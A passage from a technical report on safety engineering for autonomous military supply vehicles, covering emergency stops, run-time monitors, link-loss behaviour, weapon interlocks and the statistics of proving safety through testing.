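The unit's engineers choose to record the analysis of the network as incomplete and the software's contribution to the risk as High. They then look for a way to rely less on the network. If a run-time monitor with its own sensor can stop the vehicle in time, the driving software moves from category 1 to category 2. The driving software's index stays at 1, but the monitor is now the last protection for a person on the track, so it also needs the highest level of rigour. The developers can meet that level if the monitor is only a few hundred lines of ordinary code.

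## Designing safeguards that replace the remote driver

A run-time monitor could make safety depend less on the driving software. Before building one, engineers should check whether they can remove the danger more simply.

### The order of preference

The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) ranks safeguards from most to least effective, following MIL-STD-882E. The supply vehicle's engineers consider them in that order for the hazard of hitting a person.

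| Order of preference | Option for the supply vehicle |
|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Route the vehicle where nobody walks |
| Change the design to reduce the risk | Fit gears that cannot drive it faster than 15 km/h |
| Add a safety device | Contact bumper, run-time monitor, emergency stop |
| Provide a warning | Flashing lamp or horn |
| Use procedures, training, signs or protective equipment | Curfew, briefings, signs along the track |

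Options near the bottom depend on somebody noticing the right thing and acting in time. The gears still limit the speed if the software fails or a soldier forgets a briefing, but a lamp helps only people who see it, and at night it also shows the enemy where the vehicle is.

Using the field track removes most of the danger to villagers, but there are soldiers on every route, so the engineers also need options from further down the list. An emergency stop counts as a device, but one that a soldier has to press has the same weaknesses as a warning.

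### The American precepts

The same guide contains 36 short rules, or precepts, with nine on managing a programme, 12 on operation and 15 on design. They are recommendations, but a programme that departs from one should record its reasons, and the risk acceptance authority should review anything the departure contributes to the risk. Six of the precepts apply to the supply vehicle as follows.

| Precept, in brief | Application to the supply vehicle |
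|---|---|
| Treat the vehicle as unsafe until someone verifies a safe state | A soldier who finds it parked checks that the motors are off before walking in front |
| Obey valid commands only from the authorised controller | It ignores a second handset, even one of the same model |
| One operator keeps control throughout a handover | The first soldier stays in charge until the second confirms receiving the video |
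| Minimise single failures that cause high or serious risks | The brakes and the motor cut-off do not share a cable |
| Validate newly learned behaviour before it affects safety | The detector does not retrain itself in the field |
| Put people's safety first when vehicles work beside them | The unit gives up the vehicle if saving it would endanger a soldier |

### Emergency stops and stopping distance

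Suppose a manufacturer offers the unit a faster supply vehicle that travels at 8 metres per second (29 km/h). A soldier's reaction and the radio link together take 1.5 seconds, and the brakes then slow the vehicle by 4 metres per second every second. The formula used for the operating limits gives a stopping distance of

*d* = (8 × 1.5) + 8² / (2 × 4) = 12 + 8 = 20 metres

The vehicle covers more of this distance during the delay than while braking. Cutting the delay by one second would shorten the distance by 8 metres, as much as fitting brakes that stopped the vehicle instantly.

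Keeping people 20 metres away, the vehicle's stopping distance on dry ground, would still not be enough. The vehicle takes 3.5 seconds to stop, and a villager walking towards it covers about 5 metres in that time. If wet ground halves the braking, the vehicle needs 28 metres and 5.5 seconds to stop, and the villager covers about 8 metres, so they must start at least 36 metres apart. The unit's rule of doubling the dry stopping distance gives 40 metres, which is enough for this case. The distance should apply on every side because a steering fault could send the vehicle off its path.

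With the same delay and brakes, stopping distance varies greatly with speed. The highest speed below is the target for an 8.5-tonne US Army test vehicle that Wagner, Koopman and colleagues used to develop safeguards (*Building Safer UGVs with Run-time Safety Invariants*, 2009).

| Speed | Travel before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km/h | 2.1 m | 0.2 m | 2.3 m |
| 15 km/h | 6.3 m | 2.2 m | 8.4 m |
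| 29 km/h | 12 m | 8 m | 20 m |
| 80 km/h | 33 m | 62 m | 95 m |

Wagner and colleagues consider large stand-off distances acceptable only during testing, because in real operations people have to work beside the vehicle. The unit could keep people 40 metres away from a test track, but not from a vehicle passing the unit's own trenches. There the faster model would have to slow to 5 km/h, which removes much of the reason for buying it.

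### What kind of stop

*ARC-2* (2026), a proposed scheme for governing autonomous systems, lists the three kinds of stop in the machinery standard IEC 60204-1. Category 0 cuts the power immediately. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power, while Category 2 leaves the power on after a controlled stop. The supply vehicle normally uses Category 1 because locking the tracks on wet clay could make it slide. If controlled braking does not begin promptly, a separate circuit cuts the power and the spring-loaded brake engages.

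Cutting the power is not safe for every machine. A two-legged robot falls over without power, so the safe state in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) is standing still and balanced. That robot stays stopped until a person clears the cause of the stop and resets the robot. The supply vehicle follows the same rule, so releasing the stop button does not make it drive off.

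Another machinery standard, ISO 13850, forbids using an emergency stop as a substitute for other safeguards. The unit's step 2 is weak in this respect because it relies on a soldier with a stop button to protect people. The standard may not bind an army, but its reasoning still applies, since the button does nothing until the soldier notices the danger and presses it. The engineers therefore also require the bumper and a working monitor before step 2 can start.

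Soldiers may also hesitate to press the button. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) notes that people tend to avoid emergency stops because restarting is slow and costly, and proposes a separate button for a temporary pause. A pause button would suit step 2, where the soldier should press early and often. But the proposed pause can end by itself after a set time, which would be dangerous if somebody had fallen in front of the vehicle. The unit therefore adds a pause button but requires the soldier to end each pause.

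### Stopping by radio under jamming

A button that sends a "stop" message fails under jamming because the message never arrives. The usual remedy is for the soldier's handset to send "you may move" several times a second, and for the vehicle to brake if no new message arrives within a set time. Each message is numbered so that the vehicle does not mistake a delayed one for a new one. At 8 metres per second, a time limit of one second can add up to 8 metres to the stopping distance.

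This arrangement protects a person on the track but lets anyone with a jammer stop the vehicle. As with the convoy trucks, a halt can endanger others, for example by drawing fire towards soldiers near a load of ammunition. The Department of Defense defines a safe state as one with acceptable risk for the operating mode and environment, so a stopped vehicle is not automatically in a safe state.

Sometimes the vehicle can choose where to stop. Utah State University's *Intelligent Urgent Stop for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes an algorithm that uses the terrain, nearby obstacles and the vehicle's movement to find a safe stopping point. The algorithm identifies surface conditions within a few seconds. At 8 metres per second, the vehicle would travel 24 metres during three seconds of analysis, so it would have to keep a stopping point ready. If a person steps out ahead, it should brake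 without first choosing where to stop.

### A separate safety controller

Developers change driving software constantly, and much of it is open source. If that software also had to stop the vehicle safely, they would have to repeat the safety work after every change. *Ensuring Safe Control of Automated/Autonomous Ground Vehicles* (Underhill, Delecki and Sullivan, 2025) presents a way to provide safety functions while letting developers change the driving software quickly.

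Moog's *Ensuring Safe Control of Automated and Autonomous Ground Vehicles* describes the resulting product, a two-channel safety computer that Underhill and Delecki helped to develop. It monitors the vehicle independently of the driving software and can slow or stop the vehicle. It takes signals from wired and wireless stop buttons, satellite positioning, motion sensors and radar. It can also keep the vehicle inside a mapped boundary and stop a whole fleet at once.

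Moog rates the controller's integrity as comparable to SIL 2 or PL d, grades that industrial standards use for the reliability of safety functions. A single fault should not disable the protection. However, such a grade does not show that the radar will detect a soldier lying in a ditch. The radar's range is only a few metres. If it is 4 metres, the unit's stopping rule limits the supply vehicle to about 7 km/h. Moog also promises protection in training "without sacrificing full combat capability", so a buyer should ask which protections stay on in combat.

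The controller has to be independent in practice. The Department of Defense gives the example of a ground vehicle whose stability checks run on a different processor from its navigation software. A shared battery, camera or brake cable could undo that separation. Some changes to the driving software can still affect even an independent controller. If a new version drives closer to walls, for example, the radar may stop the vehicle constantly.

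### How a run-time monitor works

Wagner and colleagues built their monitor around a few conditions that must always hold, without trying to list every possible cause of failure. The monitor stops the vehicle if any of five things happens.

| Trigger | What the monitor measures |
|---|---|
| The operator commands an emergency stop | Radio messages with an error-detecting code |
| The operator's controller goes silent | Whether valid messages still arrive |
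| The driving computer goes silent | Whether it still sends valid driving commands |
| The vehicle exceeds the operator's speed limit | Wheel speed, compared with the chosen limit |
| Two speed measurements disagree | Readings from the motor controllers and from separate wheel sensors |

The last trigger deals with a problem that the monitor created. The monitor first took its speed readings from the motor controllers, sealed units that the team could not fully check. A false reading could have kept it from detecting that the vehicle was speeding. The engineers therefore added sensors in the wheel hubs, with separate wiring and largely separate power.

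In a short, repeating cycle, the monitor reads its inputs, checks the conditions, sets the brake signal and reports its status. If a condition fails, the monitor cuts the signal that holds the mechanical brakes off, and the brakes engage. They stay on until all the conditions hold again and the operator presses reset. If the monitor fails its self-check, a separate hardware timer stops the vehicle.

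This design is easy to test, because engineers can break each condition on purpose and see whether the vehicle stops. The monitor ensures that the vehicle obeys a stop command and a speed limit, but it does not detect people, so it is enough only if somebody is watching the road.

The supply vehicle's monitor therefore has its own laser range sensor, which measures the distance to the nearest solid object ahead. The monitor gets the vehicle's speed from both the track sensors and a motion sensor. At 15 km/h the vehicle needs 6.4 metres to stop, and the monitor brakes if anything solid is within 8 metres. The driving software should react at 13 metres, so it has just over a second to start slowing before the monitor brakes. The monitor's trigger distance shrinks as the vehicle slows, so a normal stop does not set it off.

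Resetting the vehicle after it brakes is harder when nobody is watching. The monitor could release the brakes once the path looks clear, but a person might have fallen too close to the vehicle for the sensor to detect. The unit therefore requires a soldier to check the video or walk to the vehicle before it moves again. If the enemy is jamming the link, the vehicle may stand in the open for hours.

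### False alarms

False alarms can make a monitor useless. At full speed, the supply vehicle covers its 11 km in 44 minutes. If the monitor checks the path ten times a second, it makes about 26,400 checks per trip. Even if only one check in 100,000 wrongly triggers the brakes, the vehicle will make a needless stop on roughly one trip in four. To limit needless stops to one trip in 100, the monitor could raise no more than about one false alarm in 2.6 million checks.

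The engineers could require three detections in a row before the monitor brakes. This would filter out random sensor noise but delay braking by another 0.2 seconds, or 0.8 metres at full speed. It would not help with tall grass, which triggers every check until the vehicle has passed it. Cutting the grass might work better than changing the software, but it would make the track more visible from the air.

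Another way to reduce the harm from false alarms is to let the monitor respond with something milder than a stop. *Safety Monitor for Off-Road Planning with Uncertainty Bounded Bekker Costs* describes a monitor that predicts how far the wheels will sink and how close the vehicle is to rolling over. If either risk is too high, it slows the vehicle, keeps it further from soft ground or stops it on firmer soil. *Runtime Safety Assurance of Autonomous Last-Mile Delivery Vehicles in Urban-like Environment* (Aslam, Aniculaesei and colleagues, 2024) similarly lets delivery vehicles switch to a restricted driving mode, with a control centre watching the fleet. A false alarm then delays the vehicle by a few minutes instead of ending the trip. The supply vehicle still brakes fully for a person within stopping distance.

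### Inputs unlike the training data

A range sensor can detect an obstacle, but it doesn't show whether the driving software has interpreted the scene correctly. Engineers therefore also look for *out-of-distribution* inputs, which are unlike the data used to train the network. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates the problem with a car trained to read European road signs. A Chinese sign is outside the car's operating limits, while a rare European sign is within them but may have appeared too rarely in the training data for the network to learn it. The network may also have failed to learn a sign because of how its developers trained it.

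The supply vehicle can have all of these problems. Snow is outside its limits, while a soldier crawling under a thermal blanket is within them but probably rare in the training images. The network might also miss a person standing against a fence, even after training on hundreds of similar images. That image may not look unusual, so a test for unfamiliar images could easily fail to flag it.

Some conditions are easier to measure directly. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) sets numerical limits on light, fog, rain and speed for a self-parking car, and uses live measurements to estimate how far to trust the car's object detector. The paper's categories are too coarse for the supply vehicle, because the densest fog category covers any visibility below 60 metres and the night runs depend on whether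 the sensors can pick out a person at 13 metres.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also used simulated driving to refine the limits automatically. If the fog figure is visibility in metres, as in their table of limits, one of the refined rules allows the car to operate in heavy rain when visibility is below about 2.6 km but not when it is better. Such a rule may reflect a quirk of the simulation, so an engineer should check it before a vehicle relies on it.

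Even a good detector of unfamiliar images produces many false alarms when such images are rare. If one image in 100 is unfamiliar, a detector that flags 95 per cent of unfamiliar images and 5 per cent of familiar ones will raise 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones in 10,000 images. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the unfamiliar images. A measured detection rate also applies only to the kinds of image tested, so a detector that flags snow reliably may miss smoke. The unit uses these alarms to slow the vehicle to 5 km/h and does not count on them to protect a person on the track.

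### What to do when the link drops

A vehicle that loses its link can stop where it is, wait in cover, return or continue.

| Behaviour | When it is safest | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | A person was steering, or people may be close | The vehicle may block a road or stand in view of the enemy |
| Wait in cover | Cover is close and the jamming is likely to be short | The enemy can learn the waiting places |
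| Return | The vehicle has just used the route and can detect obstacles on the way back | Somebody may have mined or entered the route since |
| Continue | The software can finish the task safely without help | Nobody can cancel the trip |

The best choice also depends on what has failed. The Department of Defense describes an unmanned boat whose steering cable snapped. The boat went into its preset safe state and spun in circles until it ran out of fuel. A remote shut-off could have ended this sooner. In another of the department's examples, a ground vehicle lost its signal and backed up to a preset exit point at reduced speed, using a rear sensor to avoid obstacles. A vehicle without that sensor would be unable to detect obstacles behind it.

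Under the unit's existing plan, the supply vehicle stops immediately in steps 1 and 2 but continues on the night runs. In the last kilometre, it stops immediately in every step because a soldier is steering.

The vehicle should distinguish an expected loss of signal from an unexpected one. If the map shows that a hill always blocks the signal for 200 metres, losing it there is normal. The engineers also put an expiry time on every command. Otherwise, a "forward" command sent during jamming might reach the vehicle 40 seconds later, when somebody is standing in front of it.

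### Interlocks for weapons

The supply vehicle has no weapon, but its unit might later send an armed robot to escort it. The robot would need *interlocks*, which prevent an action until certain conditions are met. A physical interlock can disconnect power from the gun's firing circuit until shortly before use, and solid stops can keep the barrel from pointing at the robot itself. A software interlock can reject a command to fire if the operator has not armed the gun.

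The Department of Defense recommends at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent firing on its own. Arming and firing should require two different messages, sent in the right order by two separate actions of the controller. The messages should include the robot's identifier, so that a command meant for one robot does not fire another. These rules would help with a fault like the loose wire in SWORDS, because a loose wire could not produce two valid messages in sequence. The wire might still bypass the software and energise the firing circuit, so the physical power switch is also needed.

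Under the precepts, a robot that loses its communications link should not select new targets, and its permission to attack targets a person has already approved should expire. The robot should also ignore an old command to fire when the link returns. During training on a range, several people may each need their own cease-fire button.

The precepts are less clear about software that gives permission to fire. One allows a weapon to fire with the consent of a controller, which may be software, under criteria that a human operator has set or verified. The guidance on another says that AI cannot control firing systems. An engineer could reconcile the two by letting software give consent only if it follows simple, fixed rules.

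### Whether to drop the stop button

Some engineers question whether a vehicle in combat should have a remote stop button. *Removing the Big Red Button* (2024), a workshop paper on uncrewed ground vehicles in complex military environments, takes its title from that idea. There is a serious case for removing the button. It fails under jamming unless the vehicle also stops when it loses the signal, and in that case an enemy can stop the vehicle by jamming it. When the vehicle is close to a person, the soldier may press the button too late. A programme that relies on the button may also neglect safeguards that would work without it.

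In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) make a related argument about human control in general. They think close control of each action suits machines with little autonomy, but that as autonomy increases, a commander should set the purpose, limits and acceptable risk and let the machine act within them. Many Western armies aim to command human subordinates this way. But this style depends on trust and shared understanding, and Hepworth and colleagues rate several of its principles as only partly applicable to machines. A human subordinate who gets a strange order can also recognise that something is wrong.

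American guidance has become less strict about the operator's ability to abort a mission. In the draft precepts presented in *Unmanned System Safety Precepts* (Alex, 2018), the operator "must" be able to do so. The 2021 version says "should" and adds "if appropriate and feasible", though a separate precept still calls for an abort function that puts the vehicle in a safe state.

The best reason to keep the stop button is that it works against hazards nobody has identified. A soldier can stop a vehicle that is behaving oddly without knowing why, whereas a monitor reacts only to what it measures. *A Safety Reasoning Copilot Design for Future Uncrewed Ground Vehicles (UGVs)* (Frederick, 2024) describes direct human control as still the expected way to ensure safety in complex settings such as congested terrain. The button is also useful at depots, on ranges and during repairs, where people often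 stand close to the vehicle and jamming is less likely.

A vehicle can keep its remote stop button without having to stop whenever the radio link fails. On the night runs, the supply vehicle obeys a stop command if one arrives and continues if the link fails. When the engineers calculate the risk of those runs, they assume the remote button provides no protection. They also fit all four sides of the hull with large stop buttons that work without a radio. An enemy soldier could press one, but anyone that close could disable the vehicle anyway.

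## Testing and how much it can show

The unit's risk estimate for the night runs depends on the detector, the monitor and the brakes. In a test, a single collision with a dummy can quickly show that one of these does not work, but showing that the vehicle hardly ever hits anyone takes far longer. A short calculation gives the minimum length of testing.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose mishaps happen independently at a constant average rate of *r* per hour. The chance of getting through one hour without a mishap is about 1 − *r*, and the chance of getting through *T* hours is (1 − *r*)ᵀ. When *r* is small, this is almost exactly *e*⁻ʳᵀ. The engineers keep testing until a vehicle with a rate of *r* would have only a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record:

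*e*⁻ʳᵀ = 0.05, so *T* = ln 20 / *r* ≈ 3 / *r*

Testers therefore need about 3/*r* hours without a mishap to show with 95 per cent confidence that the mishap rate is below *r*. If one mishap occurs, they need about 4.7/*r* hours, which comes from setting the chance of no more than one mishap in *T* hours, *e*⁻ʳᵀ(1 + *rT*), to 0.05. The table assumes a fleet of 50 supply vehicles that each drive 8 hours a day, or 400 hours a day in total.

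| Rate to rule out | Hours with no mishap | Time for the fleet | Hours with one mishap | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 7.5 days | 4,700 | 12 days |
| 1 per 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 2 years | 470,000 | 3 years |
| 1 per million hours | 3 million | 20 years | 4.7 million | 32 years |

"95 per cent confidence" means that a vehicle with a mishap rate of *r* or worse would pass the test no more than one time in 20. It does not mean that there is a 95 per cent chance the vehicle is safe enough, although people often read it that way. Good vehicles can also fail. A vehicle whose true rate is a third of *r* will have at least one mishap, and so fail, in 63 per cent of such tests, and one whose true rate is a tenth of *r* will fail about a quarter of the time.

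The engineers have to decide before the test how many mishaps they will allow. Suppose they plan for none, have one after 2,000 hours, and then extend the test to 4,700 hours. A vehicle with a rate of exactly *r* can now pass with either no mishaps in the planned test or one in the extended test, so its chance of passing rises from 5 to 7.6 per cent. Extending the test after every mishap weakens the result each time.

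The supply vehicle's estimated residual risk was one serious injury in 100,000 trips. Confirming that by driving would take 300,000 trips without a serious injury, or 1,000 years at the unit's 300 trips a year. If nobody is hurt in the 100 supervised trips in step 2, that rules out only a rate above about 3 injuries in 100 trips.

### When earlier hours stop counting

The rule assumes that neither the vehicle nor the statistical pattern of its operating conditions changes. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) accepts constant-rate calculations under those assumptions, but military developers can rarely rely on either for long.

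Suppose the engineers retrain the detector after 2,000 of the 3,000 clean hours. If the old hours still count in full, the test rules out a rate above one mishap per 1,000 hours. If none of them count, the remaining 1,000 hours rule out only a rate above one per 333 hours. The same problem arises when the vehicle moves from a dry track to a wood or from summer to winter.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* can preserve some of the old evidence. The assessor starts with a limited belief about the failure rate, updates it with test results, and makes the least favourable assumption about anything the belief leaves uncertain. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies the method to a self-driving car that stays in one city as the seasons change. If weather statistics, routes and traffic data give the assessor good reason to think that the new season is no more dangerous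 than the old one, the car needs fewer new miles. An army would struggle to justify the same conclusion about a new stretch of front, because the danger there depends on what the enemy does.

Repeating the same test also adds less evidence than the number of hours suggests. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, points out that a trained network that has stopped learning always gives the same answer to the same input, so its errors are systematic. If the detector misses a soldier lying beside one particular fence post, all 50 vehicles will miss that soldier every night, and driving past the fence 10,000 times when no one is there will never reveal the fault.

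Despite these problems, a contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system safety mailing list, defends the zero-failure calculation as a best-case check. If a safety claim fails even when every past hour counts in full, the claim is overoptimistic. This use is modest but valuable to an official who has to judge a contractor's figures.

### From RAND's warning to Waymo's record

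*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, contains the best-known calculation of how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety before going on sale. American drivers were then having 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars had no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by the time of the report.

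Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. A decade later, Waymo has covered almost exactly the distance they calculated, mostly by carrying passengers. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Compared with average human drivers in the same areas, they were in 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured someone and 95 per cent fewer that caused a serious injury or death (about 3, compared with about 58 for human drivers).

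Waymo still does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it has too few miles to detect a difference. It also pools the miles driven on successive software releases, so its results do not show how safe any single version is.

Independent evidence supports the general result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, examined about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026), the cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police than human drivers did, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. City results ranged from 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. The IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not have to publish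 their mileage.

### Why the road results do not carry over

Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in cities with no appreciable snowfall. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) say the cars use only urban roads that the company has already mapped. A car can request help from a remote human when it meets something confusing, but a military supply vehicle cannot do so when its communications are jammed. Waymo's cars in Phoenix also do not face opponents who lay mines or fill the street with smoke to stop them.

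There is also no good human benchmark for a military robot. Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers by using police records of crashes and official estimates of miles driven, but Ukraine's count of robot missions leaves out the failures. Few armies could build a record comparable to Waymo's. The fleet of 50 supply vehicles, driving at 15 km/h for 8 hours a day, would need about 200 years to match its mileage.

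An army base is the military setting most like Waymo's. Nieberg reports that five companies have moved on to testing their vehicles in a pilot at Fort Benning, which is due to include performance evaluations until late 2026. Good results there would support using driverless vans on mapped base roads, but would provide very little evidence of how they would perform on a field track near the front.

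### The off-road record

DARPA's RACER programme has produced some of the most substantial public evidence about driving off-road at speed. The main figures come from two DARPA publications, *RACER's off-road autonomous vehicles teams navigate third test* (2023) and *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024).

| | March 2023 | Late 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | Mojave Desert, with rocks, bushes and ditches | Texas training areas, with trees, slopes and creek crossings |
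| Distance | 246 miles (396 km) in 24.6 hours | More than 150 miles (240 km) |
| Runs | More than 55, of about 4 to 11 miles | More than 30, of 3 to 10 miles |
| Top speed | About 25 mph (40 km/h) | 30 mph (48 km/h) |
| Human presence | Nobody on board, safety operator in a chase vehicle | Nobody on board |
| Interventions | No count published | No count published |

The Texas experiment is the more convincing of the two because the teams had never seen data from the area and had no practice runs before the official courses. Results were equivalent on the runs held at night. A 12-ton tracked vehicle also covered more than 30 miles, but it was following a set route, which is easier.

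DARPA set targets for how often people had to intervene, so it presumably counted the interventions, and it said the 2023 desert runs needed less human interaction than before. Outsiders don't have the count, so they can't tell whether an operator stepped in once a day or once a mile. Even if the 24.6 hours in the desert passed without a mishap, that would rule out only mishap rates higher than about one every 8 hours.

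DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) covers the last trials, in autumn 2025. Army engineers used the heavy vehicle to clear a path through a minefield in a demonstration at Fort Hood, and a reconnaissance squadron sent smaller vehicles on long scouting trips during a mock battle in California. DARPA describes the vehicles as crossing complex terrain "without human intervention", but gives no distances, speeds or number of attempts. It also reports that developers can now retrain the software for new terrain in a day instead of weeks. This is useful to commanders, but it means a new version can arrive long before anyone has finished testing the old one.

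The Army's trials in 2026 were closer to real use. Four of Overland AI's Ultra vehicles spent a month with a brigade of the 82nd Airborne Division at Fort Polk, Louisiana, working by day and night over distances of more than 10 km. They roughly halved supply delivery time, according to The Defense Post's *Overland AI Ultra Vehicles Complete US Army Training*, which gives no total mileage, speeds or interventions. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Overland AI demonstrates autonomous maneuver and battlefield networking in joint military exercise* reports that two Ultras crossed berms and anti-vehicle ditches during an exercise in the Moroccan Sahara in April and May. The Ultra's often-quoted top speed of 35 mph and range of 100 miles, given in Mobility Engineering Technology's *U.S. Army Tests Innovative Autonomous Tactical Vehicle Prototype*, are specifications, not trial results. The October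 2026 trial at Fort Knox also produced no public failure figures.

Academic tests are much smaller, but the papers on them describe interventions better. *FLINT* (2026) counts every interval in which the operator switches off autonomous driving, for any reason. Its best version reached an autonomy rate of 99.0 per cent, but the longest stretch that any version drove without help was 810 metres, at an average of about 2 km/h. The supply vehicle's unsupervised route is nearly 14 times as long.

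*Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments* (2026) uses a narrower definition of an intervention. The operator intervenes only when the vehicle is about to enter dangerous terrain or has chosen a route from which it would have to double back. A nervous operator who stops the vehicle too early adds to the count under the broader definition but not under this one, so a buyer cannot compare the two counts. In *TravSUITE* (2026), the operator drives the vehicle past the obstacle by remote control and then hands control back. On a night run nobody would be there to do that, so each situation that needed such an intervention could leave the vehicle stranded or cause an accident.

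Some off-road tests cover only part of what an autonomous military vehicle must do. *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026) reports a full-sized military buggy driving itself over rough ground at 5 metres per second (18 km/h). The vehicle had a three-dimensional model of the terrain in advance and used satellite positioning, with a reported accuracy of a few centimetres, instead of cameras or lasers. The experiment is good evidence about steering and rollover, but not about detecting people or coping with jamming.

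### Counting encounters instead of hours

Most hours of driving contain nothing dangerous. *Scenario testing* saves time by creating the dangerous situation repeatedly. The supply vehicle's engineers had assumed that a person is in its path on one trip in 50. They would need 150,000 trips without a collision to show by ordinary driving that it hits someone on fewer than one trip in 50,000. If they instead put 3,000 dummies in its path and it stops for all of them, they can claim with 95 per cent confidence that it fails to stop for fewer than one person in 1,000. Multiplying that limit by one in 50 gives a limit of one collision in 50,000 trips. At 20 encounters an hour, the test takes 150 hours.

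The saving depends on two assumptions that the engineers have to defend. The first is that the figure of one trip in 50 is right, and it could change overnight if a unit retreats along the track. The second is that the dummies resemble the people the vehicle will meet, including in their warmth if the vehicle uses a thermal camera. The encounters also have to vary in place, clothing, light and background, because the detector's errors are systematic and stopping for the same dummy in the same spot 3,000 times would show almost nothing.

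The engineers report the miss rate separately for four postures, by day and at night, so they need eight sets of 3,000 encounters to get the same assurance for every combination. They could reasonably accept a weaker result for some conditions and set stricter operating limits there. For example, 300 encounters without a miss, all with people lying down at night, would support a miss rate below one in 100 for that combination.

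### Breaking the vehicle on purpose

In *fault injection*, engineers deliberately cause a failure and check how the vehicle responds. They take the faults from their hazard analysis and run each test on a closed track. In an afternoon, they can test a combination that could take years to occur by chance, such as a sensor failing just as somebody steps on to the track.

| Fault | Required response |
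|---|---|
| Freeze the camera picture with a dummy ahead | The monitor's own laser sensor triggers the brakes |
| Make the track sensors read zero during a slide | The brakes stay on while the motion sensor detects movement |
| Switch off the driving computer | The monitor stops the vehicle |
| Shift the satellite position by 30 metres | The vehicle detects the conflict with the distance travelled and stays on the track |
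| Replay a "forward" command that is 40 seconds old | The vehicle ignores the command |

Passing a fault test shows that a safeguard worked against that fault at that moment, but not how often the fault will occur. Combinations of faults are a bigger problem, because 20 single faults make 190 pairs, and the result may depend on which fault comes first. Engineers therefore test the pairs of faults most likely to occur together, such as mud on the camera and mud on the laser sensor.

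Testers also ask a few soldiers to play the enemy and stop the vehicle by any safe means they can think of, such as smoke, logs or a false satellite signal. This produces a useful list of tricks that work, but the soldiers' success rate is a poor guide to how often a real enemy would succeed, since a real enemy has more time and better equipment.

### Simulation and how to check it

A simulator can run thousands of fault combinations overnight without endangering anyone. RACER had a companion simulation programme, RACER-Sim, which was meant to let teams test parts of their software without spending large amounts of time and money in the field (DARPA, 2022). In the programme's call for proposals, DARPA also asked for ways of "bridging the gap from simulation to the real world", which it evidently did not consider a solved problem.

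Simulation also lets developers test accidents too dangerous to stage. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging evidence about deaths, which Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to provide on the road. The strength of the evidence depends on how realistically the simulation reproduces the cars, the roads and the other driver.

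The engineers check the supply vehicle's simulator one part at a time, starting with braking. Suppose the simulator predicts a stop in 6.4 metres, but ten real stops on wet clay average 9 metres. The engineers correct the simulated ground, then test the prediction on a different slope, because a simulator will match the data used to adjust it.

Next, testers compare the detector's results on simulated and real images of the same scenes. If it misses 1 in 100 crawling dummies in simulation and 8 in 100 on the real track, the simulated images are probably too clean. Testers compare each posture separately because a simulation that produces too many misses of standing people and too few of people lying down could still match the overall miss rate on the real track.

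Finally, the engineers write down what the simulator predicts for a new field test before they run the test. If the predictions closely match the results, they can use the simulator for similar conditions. They should not use it for deep snow if all their comparisons came from mud. Running a million simulated trips instead of a thousand reduces random error, but not the error caused by leaving a hazard out of the simulator.

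### Bringing in soldiers by stages

Trials with soldiers show how people will use a vehicle in practice. ASDNews' *Overland AI completes successful deployment with 3rd Brigade 82nd Airborne Division* (2026) reports that after the Fort Polk exercise, the company's chief executive praised the soldiers for expanding the vehicles' use to many kinds of mission on their own. Testers should treat this as a warning, because soldiers who find new uses for a vehicle may take it into conditions that nobody has tested.

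The Army tends to start with small numbers of vehicles. *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy* (John, 2025) reports that in 2025 it gave three companies contracts to fit self-driving equipment to squad vehicles, for soldiers to evaluate in May 2026. The Army also plans to test supply robots in the cold at Camp Ripley, Minnesota, according to *US Army to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic* (Peck, 2026). Such a test can help set operating limits for ice and snow, but it is far too short to measure the rate of serious injuries.

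Statistics can guide the size of each stage. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which developers limit early use and expand it as safe operation accumulates. At each stage they ask only whether the next short period is likely to be free of failures. In a simplified calculation that starts by treating every failure rate per trip as equally likely, 100 trips without a failure give a 91 per cent chance that the next 10 will also be clean, but only a 1 per cent chance for the next 10,000. The unit can therefore justify a few more trips long before it can justify using a whole fleet. People on the track are at risk at every stage, so the safeguards have to work from the first trip.

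### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

Developers and military buyers both have reasons to interpret test results favourably. The US Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 as an independent check. The armed services run most of the tests, and the office reviews their plans for major programmes and reports to the defence secretary and Congress on whether a system works in realistic conditions.

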